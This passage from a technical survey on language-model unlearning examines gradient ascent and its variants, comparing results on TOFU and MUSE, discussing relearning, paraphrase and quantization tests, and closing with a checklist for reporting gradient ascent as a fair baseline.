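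A third analysis gives the size of the error in linear regression. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, treat GradDiff as minimizing the retain loss minus $\rho$ times the forget loss. With $\rho = -1$ this is the original training, and with $\rho = 0$ it is retraining, so any positive $\rho$ overshoots the target. For a single forget example, their formulas reduce to

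$$\text{original: } \frac{\varepsilon}{1+s}, \qquad \text{retrained: } \varepsilon, \qquad \text{GradDiff: } \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho s},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the retrained model's error on the example and $s$ measures how unusual the example is compared with the retain data. At $s = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$, the original model's error is two thirds of the retrained model's, and GradDiff's is twice as large. As $\rho s$ approaches one, GradDiff's error grows without limit. An unusual example is therefore the riskiest one to unlearn this way.

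Plain gradient ascent does worse in this setting because its objective contains no retain data. Even where a penalty on large weights gives it a stationary point, that point depends only on the forget examples and keeps nothing the model learned from the retain data. Zhao and colleagues extend their formulas to neural networks only as an approximation near the retrained model.

### Memorizing first, then moving the other way

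If ascent is neither a reversal nor stable, a developer may not need it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, use only ordinary training. They first train a copy of the model to memorize the forget set even better, while a KL penalty keeps its predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

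$$\theta_{\text{forget}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{original}} - \theta_{\text{memorized}}).$$

If memorizing raised a weight from 2.0 to 2.1 and $\alpha$ is 4, the new weight is 1.6. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on MUSE's news articles. The scores measure overlap with the correct text or answers, and the ideal privacy leakage is zero.

| Model | Copying of forget text | Knowledge of forget text | Knowledge of retain text | Privacy leakage |
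|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |
| Extrapolation, $\alpha = 2$ | 18.2 | 19.8 | 55.2 | −32.0 |
| Extrapolation, $\alpha = 4$ | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 | −19.8 |
| Extrapolation, $\alpha = 8$ | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 | 35.8 |

Extrapolation kept nearly all the knowledge the model was meant to retain, which gradient ascent destroyed. At $\alpha = 4$, the paper's default, it removed far more than retraining would. At $\alpha = 2$, its copying was much closer to the retrained model's, though the privacy attack still detected signs that the model had trained on the forget articles.

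The comparison slightly favors the new method, because it has a KL penalty and plain ascent has no protection. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty in a test on TOFU, extrapolation and gradient ascent scored within 0.01 of each other on all twelve measures. This is probably because extrapolating from a single plain training step is equivalent to gradient ascent. After that step, $\theta_{\text{memorized}}$ equals $\theta_{\text{original}} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_F$, so extrapolating gives $\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_F$, which is one step of gradient ascent with the learning rate $\alpha\eta$.

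The two methods behave differently over longer runs. Memorizing slows down as the text's probability approaches one, so the weights stop moving and the extrapolated model stays within a limited distance of the original. Huang and colleagues' proof that training converges without collapse covers only the memorizing stage. It doesn't limit the damage from a large $\alpha$, and the model did lose retained knowledge at $\alpha = 8$. On TOFU, forget quality for Llama 2 7B improved modestly, from 0.014 with gradient ascent to 0.063 at $\alpha = 4$, just above the passing mark.

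### Paraphrases and indirect questions

The remaining tests are for a model that still writes well. A broken model passes many of them, and most other measures of forgetting, because it can't write coherent text.

The simplest test is to ask for the same information in other words. Lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others, which can include paraphrases that reveal the same fact. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls this the squeezing effect.

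Yu and colleagues tested for this difference under gradient ascent with Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote 40 unsafe prompts, each with two differently worded harmful answers and one refusal, and trained the model on all three answers in six orders. They then ran ascent on one of the harmful wordings and tracked the probability of the other. After ten epochs, the other wording had also become less likely than the refusal in two of the six orders. In the remaining four, only the targeted wording's probability fell. The text, the algorithm and the final task were the same in all six cases, so a successful paraphrase test on one model is weak evidence that another model would pass.

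The tester should measure the log-probability of several rewordings before and after unlearning, and compare each drop with the drop for the exact wording. Indirect questions are a stronger test. If the forget set contains "Where was this author born?", the tester can ask which authors came from that city, or pose a puzzle that needs the birthplace as a step. If even one question draws out the fact, it is still in the model, as happened with many facts in the GradDiff run by Peleg and colleagues.

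### Comparison with a retrained model

Where a retrained model exists, as in TOFU, the tester can compare its behavior with the unlearned model's. The gradient ascent run that Huang and colleagues report for Llama 2 7B on TOFU had not collapsed, with a model utility of 0.633 against the retrained model's 0.627. But its forget quality of 0.014 was below the passing mark. Its answers overlapped with the true ones more than the retrained model's did on the forget questions (0.49 against 0.41) and less on the retain set (0.90 against 0.98). The run had removed too little of the unwanted text and had also removed some of the text it should have kept.

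Two networks can have the same loss on the forgotten data and still behave differently. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and unlearned one class with several gradient-based methods, tuning each until its forget loss matched that of a network retrained without that class. The predictions still differed widely, both between methods and from the retrained network.

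Comparing a model's weights with those of a retrained model is no better, because swapping neurons inside a network changes its weights but not its outputs, as Thudi and colleagues point out. They also found no consistent relation between a membership inference score and the distance to the retrained weights (correlations of −0.29 and −0.02 on two image datasets), so a model can withstand this attack and still have weights far from those of a retrained model.

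Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used a stricter comparison on CIFAR-10. For each forget set, they produced 100 retrained networks and 100 unlearned ones, then measured how far apart the two distributions of predictions were on each image. Most runs of gradient ascent, with or without descent on the retain set, either hardly changed the original network or broke it. For one forget set of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning.

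A few runs on easy forget sets, such as ten random images, looked successful. But the researchers could only identify them afterwards, by trying many learning rates and stopping points and picking the runs that best matched the retrained networks. They call this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". A tester should set the rule for choosing a checkpoint before looking at the comparison, and report every run.

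### Brief further training

If the text is still in the weights, a little more training may bring it back much faster than a model could learn it for the first time. Golatkar and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers after gradient ascent, and the networks recovered quickly. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a test on a language model unlearned with RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activations instead of raising its loss. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge. The examples contained none of that knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights.

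A fair version of the test splits the forget set in two. The tester takes the unlearned model and a reference model that never saw the text, trains both on the first half for the same number of steps, and tests them on the second half. If only the unlearned model recovers the second half, the text was suppressed rather than forgotten. A model must not be able to infer one half from the other, or the reference model will recover the second half too.

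Slow recovery is weaker evidence of whether the text was forgotten. In the two-token example, a model that has gone through twenty steps of ascent needs twenty steps of ordinary training to return to its starting probability of 0.9, while a model with no information, at even odds, needs about ten. The first model relearns more slowly, even though it once knew the answer, because ascent pushed its probability of the answer below even odds. Tran and Woo's method aims for a long relearning delay, and the same caution applies to any score based on that delay.

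### Rounding the weights

Many operators quantize a model's weights, storing them in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. This rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values. If a group of weights spans −0.05 to 0.05, the values are about 0.0067 apart. Six steps of GA at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ move a weight by at most about 0.00006 under Adam, so at most about 1 percent of weights round to a different value than they did before unlearning. After 125 steps at that rate, the share is at most about 19 percent.

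Rounding could therefore return most of the network to the state of the rounded original, and the gentlest runs, which do the least damage, are the most vulnerable to this. A tester can't work out from this arithmetic how much text comes back, because each weight that crosses a boundary moves by a full 0.0067, much farther than ascent had moved it. Measuring the amount requires rounding the unlearned and original models identically and running the extraction and paraphrase tests on both. An adapter keeps its changes if it is stored separately at full precision, but merging it into the weights before rounding can lose them in the same way.

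An operator who plans to serve a 4-bit model should test the 4-bit version, since users won't interact with the full-precision version that passed.

### When suppression is enough

Suppression is enough for some purposes. Jang and colleagues showed that gradient ascent can make memorized passages as hard to extract as text the model has never seen, which is what matters to an owner who wants to stop verbatim copying. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reaches a similar view by considering what an attacker would need. Suppression is a sufficient defence against someone who can only send prompts and wants copied text.

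The survey sets a higher standard for private data, where an attacker may use membership inference or further training, and requires weaker internal traces of the text. For hazardous knowledge and planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave on a secret trigger, it requires true forgetting, meaning equivalence to a retrained model. It places gradient ascent and its common variants at the level of suppression, and it found no method that reliably reaches the highest level. According to the survey, suppression protects against casual prompting but not against an automated search for prompts that get around it.

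Whether suppression is enough depends largely on who has access to the model. Only someone who holds the weights can round them, and further training requires either the weights or a fine-tuning service. A company can reasonably use gradient ascent to stop a model from reciting a book if it keeps the weights private, offers no fine-tuning, and has tested the exact version it serves, but not if it publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can try to train the book back in.

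## Using gradient ascent as a baseline

Papers on unlearning regularly include gradient ascent (GA) as a baseline, a simple method that a new one should beat. The GA results often come from a ruined model. How much it means to beat GA depends on how the experimenters ran it.

### Why researchers choose it

GA needs only the trained model and the forget set. The experimenter doesn't have to find a retain set, write replacement answers or keep a copy of the original model in memory. The code differs from ordinary training code only in the sign of the loss, and the main settings are the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps.

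GA also automatically meets the limit on computation in TOFU (Maini et al.), because it trains only on the forget set. TOFU requires computation to grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, so that removing one person's data from a very large model takes little compute. Methods that also use a retain set have to limit how much of it they use, and in TOFU they train on one randomly chosen retain example for every forget example.

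Many later methods also contain GA. When a method adds a protective term to ascent, running ascent alone shows what that term contributes. Researchers can also replace the ascent term and keep the rest. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) tested GradDiff on TOFU with and without a new way of initializing adapters, and utility fell sharply in both cases. The paper attributes this to the ascent term, because replacing it with a different forgetting loss preserved most of the utility.

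Some methods reduce to GA at an extreme setting, as NPO does when $\beta$ approaches zero. Comparing NPO with GA therefore tests the effect of $\beta$, and their results should be similar when $\beta$ is very small.

### The first TOFU comparison

TOFU did much to establish GA's reputation, because so many later papers use the benchmark. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

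Maini and colleagues tested GA, GradDiff, GA with a KL penalty, and preference training on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. Preference training taught the model to answer the forget questions with one of a hundred phrases such as "I'm not sure" and also trained it on retain examples, without using ascent. All four methods ran for five epochs with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

No method reached the passing mark of 0.05 on the task that removes two authors. Forget quality never exceeded 0.01 on Llama-2-7B and stayed below 0.001 on Phi-1.5. Running ten epochs instead of five did not bring any method past the mark on Phi-1.5. Models that had never seen these authors scored between 0.77 and 0.99 when tested against one another.

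With ten or twenty authors to forget, utility dropped severely under every method. Models began to write gibberish on all four question sets after only two epochs, even when the method used retain data or the original model. One answer from the KL variant begins as a sentence about an author's book series and ends in "running running running". GradDiff did better than GA, but on the ten-author task it still made Llama-2-7B quickly lose its answers about the retained invented authors. The model lost fewer answers about real authors and kept its general knowledge almost unchanged.

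Some points on GA's curve for Llama-2-7B came very close to the retrained model in forget quality, but Maini and colleagues warn against taking this as success. A model that writes gibberish may give right and wrong answers similar, very low probabilities, so its truth ratios can resemble a retrained model's. Forget quality usually falls again as a model breaks, but a high value does not rule out a broken model.

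Maini and colleagues tried learning rates of $10^{-5}$, $10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and rejected $10^{-6}$ because it hardly changed the weights. But they fixed the number of epochs at five, which gave the lower rates too few steps for a fair trial. The comparison therefore shows how GA behaves under a schedule that suits ordinary fine-tuning, not how well it can perform.

The original paper plots its results as curves and gives no table of GA's scores. Other researchers, including Pang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, have since run GA themselves and published slightly different scores for the same model.

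### MUSE

MUSE tests GA on human-written text. In one test, the forget set is 0.8 million tokens of BBC news and the retain set is other news articles. In the other, the forget set is the Harry Potter books and the retain set is pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki. In the MUSE paper, Shi and colleagues describe GA's record as mixed. Jang and colleagues had used it to remove Enron emails with little harm, but Ilharco and colleagues found in 2023 that using it to unlearn toxic comments badly damaged a model.

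The table gives results for eight seven-billion-parameter models on each corpus. Copying is the overlap between the model's continuation of a forget passage and the true text. The two knowledge scores measure the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

| Model | News: copying | News: forget knowledge | News: retain knowledge | Books: copying | Books: forget knowledge | Books: retain knowledge |
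|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| GA with KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
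| NPO with KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |

GA scored zero in every column. The retrained model scores above zero on the forget set because it guesses, so GA's zeros are far from the target even where a low score looks good. The best run in the GA family, with the KL penalty on the books, came close to the retrained model in copying and forget knowledge but kept only half as much retain knowledge. The paper's text says that GradDiff also lost all of its utility, but the table shows that it kept 27.3 on news and 10.7 on books.

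Plain NPO failed as completely as GA. Shi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, a value at which NPO's gradient shrinks slowly during unlearning, so this result is weak evidence against NPO with a larger $\beta$.

They also enlarged the news forget set to 3.3 million tokens and, separately, sent four unlearning requests in a row. Knowledge of the retain set fell in both tests. Plain GA had already reduced it to zero with the smallest forget set, so the tests are informative mainly about the variants with a protective term.

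GA's privacy score can vary widely between collapsed models. On the news articles, Shi and colleagues measured a leakage of 5.2, just outside their accepted range of ±5. Huang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues later got values three to four times as high on the same task. GA's retain knowledge was zero in all three cases, so the differences probably reflect how each model happened to collapse.

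The GradDiff scores in Huang and colleagues' table, by contrast, exactly match those of Shi and colleagues, so Huang and colleagues probably copied them from the older paper. Reusing baseline scores saves computation, but it also keeps the original settings and stopping rule, which may have suited the older experiment better.

### Larger comparisons and their scoring programs

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) tried to make such comparisons more uniform by bringing methods, benchmarks and metrics together in one code base. It describes the field as fragmented, with many methods spread over several benchmarks. The paper compares eight unlearning methods on ten metrics and releases every checkpoint it evaluated, so other researchers can rescore the models themselves.

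In 2026, Yin and colleagues tested fourteen methods using TOFU starting models and reference models from the project, but they scored some models with the project's program and others with their own. When they ran both programs on the same fourteen unlearned models, average utility was 0.44 with the project's program and 0.27 with theirs. This 0.17 gap from scoring alone is larger than many of the improvements that papers claim over a baseline. Their conclusions held when they repeated the main comparisons with one program, but few readers could detect such a mismatch from a results table.

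### How the checkpoint decides the verdict

Gradient ascent turns a partly unlearned model into a broken one within a few steps, so the choice of checkpoint can matter more than the choice of method.

Zhang and colleagues plot each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaks. This favors GA because it shows the run before the worst damage. On the task that removes two TOFU authors, the peak came about halfway through the schedule. The same run could therefore be reported as a method with a narrow useful range or as a total failure, depending on whether a paper gives results from the peak or the last step.

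A fixed schedule is simpler, and it shows what happens when GA runs unmonitored. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) trained for ten epochs on TOFU. On the tasks with ten and twenty authors, its baselines' answers to the forget questions overlapped with the true answers far less than the retrained model's did. The paper takes this as a sign that most of the baselines' answers were nonsense.

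In MUSE, Shi and colleagues stopped each run of GA, NPO and their variants at the first epoch where retain knowledge fell below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs if it never did. On the news articles, the original model scored 55.2 on retain knowledge and the retrained one 55.0, so a drop of 0.3 was enough to end the run. On the books, the original model's 66.9 was already below the retrained model's 74.5, so every run ended after one epoch unless unlearning raised the score to at least that level.

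The rule also selects the first checkpoint that fails the condition, not the last one that meets it. For GA on the news articles, the last checkpoint that met the condition was the model before any unlearning. GA would therefore have appeared either to destroy the model or to do nothing, depending on which checkpoint the paper reported.

Any useful checkpoint would fall within the first epoch. For example, if each passage had 2,000 tokens, the news forget set would contain 400 passages, and an epoch would take about 13 steps at the batch size of 32. Shorter passages would mean more steps per epoch, and so more steps without a measurement.

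Adding retain data does not remove this problem. In the TOFU runs with GradDiff and preference training, utility first dropped sharply while forget quality rose, then slowly recovered while forget quality declined. GradDiff's results therefore also depend on the epoch at which it is evaluated, and the model at the last checkpoint may have regained some of the text it was meant to forget.

### Comparing methods at equal general ability

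Two methods that differ in both forgetting and utility are hard to rank. It is fairer to bring them to the same utility and then compare how much each has forgotten. The TOFU plots allow a rough version of this because they show forget quality against utility over the whole run, so a reader can pick a utility and compare the methods' forget quality there.

Another way is to mix the weights of the original and unlearned models:

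$$\theta_s = \theta_{\text{original}} + s\,(\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The experimenter lowers $s$ from 1 until utility reaches an agreed level, such as 95 percent of the original, and then measures forgetting. This requires a few extra evaluations per method but no further training. The mixed model may not match any checkpoint from the run, so the procedure supplements a well-tuned run but does not replace it.

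Only one pair of methods in the MUSE table has nearly equal utility. On the news articles, GA and NPO, both with the KL penalty, scored 44.8 and 45.4 on retain knowledge. Their other scores were also close, at 27.4 and 26.9 for copying, 50.2 and 49.0 for forget knowledge, and −96.1 and −95.8 for privacy leakage. At this matched utility, NPO had no visible advantage over GA, and both forgot too little. This is consistent with the small $\beta$, which makes the two losses similar.

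The books results do not include such a pair. GA with the KL penalty forgot slightly more than NPO with the same penalty but scored lower on retain knowledge (37.2 against 44.6). We cannot tell from these two points whether NPO is the better method or whether it has a similar trade-off between forgetting and retention and was merely stopped earlier.

### Should a comparison include GA at all?

Yin and colleagues (July 2026) left GA out of their panel of fourteen methods, calling it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method". Their theory concerns the points where a forgetting loss and a retain loss balance, and plain GA has no such point.

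They support this with an ablation, an experiment that replaces one part of a method to see what it contributes. In one version of the short stage they add after unlearning, they replaced the margin loss with GA. The last column of the table gives the overlap with the forget answers after an attacker trained the model on twenty of the forget examples and tested it on others.

| Final stage | Starting models | Utility | Overlap with forget answers | Overlap after the attack |
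|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.040 |
| Margin loss alone | 5 | 0.091 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Margin loss with KL penalty | 5 | 0.149 | 0.066 | 0.184 |

GA scores best in both columns that measure forgetting because the collapsed model can no longer produce coherent text, so it cannot recite the forget set either. This is a practical reason to leave GA out of comparisons. A table that ranked methods by forgetting would put a destroyed model first, and any new method would look excellent beside it on utility. Authors could also choose GA as a baseline on purpose to make a weak method look strong.

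The evidence for the zero is thin, however, because GA ran from only one of the five starting models, while the other two rows are averages over all five. The experiment also took single-example steps on an already unlearned model, so it shows little about GA with full batches on a freshly trained one. In Pang and colleagues' GA runs on two TOFU authors, the models kept nearly all of their utility.

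Low utility also doesn't distinguish GA from the methods in the panel. The panel includes PDU, which had a utility of 0.000 on the one-billion-weight model, and GradDiff, which had 0.001 on the eight-billion-weight model. None of the fourteen methods passed the forget quality test either, and the best p-value was about 0.001.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues call GA an important baseline in its own right. Including GA is useful even if it is a poor method, because its results show which metrics a collapsed model can score well on, much as a placebo group shows how many patients recover without the drug. If GA does well on a metric, a new method's success on that metric is weak evidence unless the model's utility is also checked.

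GA is a lower bound only for utility, and is closer to an upper bound for forgetting, though people who keep it as a baseline often just call it a lower bound. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) measured how each method's gradient affects performance and found that GA removed the targeted data more strongly than NPO did. A new method that forgets less than GA may still be better, because some of GA's forgetting comes from general damage to the model.

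It is reasonable to leave GA out of a theorem about points where training converges, but less reasonable to leave it out of a results table, where an extra row takes little computation. The claim that GA is not a method holds for a run without a stopping rule. With the rule that Jang and colleagues used, GA produces a definite model, which is often usable when the forget set is small.

### A checklist for a fair baseline

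An experimenter who reports GA can make the comparison informative with the following steps. They are judgements drawn from the problems above.

1. Tune the learning rate for GA itself, with as many trials as the new method receives. Try at least three rates, and allow more steps at the lower ones.
2. Save and score the model by step, and print the number of steps in the results table. Five epochs on TOFU means about 6 steps for two authors and about 62 for twenty.
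3. Write the stopping rule down before the run and apply it to every method. Report the last checkpoint that met the condition, and give the end of the full schedule as a separate row.
4. Add a row for GradDiff or for GA with a KL penalty, using the same retain data as the new method. Without that row, a gain may come entirely from the retain data.
5. Compare the methods at equal utility, either from the full curves or by mixing weights.
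6. Score every row with the same program, including the original and retrained models, and measure utility on retain examples that no method trained on. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* sets aside 400 examples for this purpose.
7. Repeat the run with several random seeds and, where possible, several forget sets.
8. Choose a few forget prompts and a few ordinary prompts in advance, and print every model's replies to them.

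Readers can judge a published GA baseline by looking for a few warning signs.

| What the paper reports | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| GA has a utility of exactly zero | The model had lost at least one ability completely, so a win over it shows little beyond avoiding that failure |
| GA has the best forgetting scores | The model may be unable to write, and the printed replies will settle the question |
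| The new method uses retain data and the only baseline is plain GA | The comparison cannot separate the method from the data |
| The settings list epochs but no learning rate or batch size | Nobody can tell how far the weights moved |
| Each method appears at its best epoch | The scores are optimistic, particularly if a retrained model helped to choose the epoch |
| The GA or GradDiff scores equal those in an older paper | The authors may have copied them, and another program may have scored the new method |
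| NPO and GA perform almost identically | The value of $\beta$ may be too small to make a difference |
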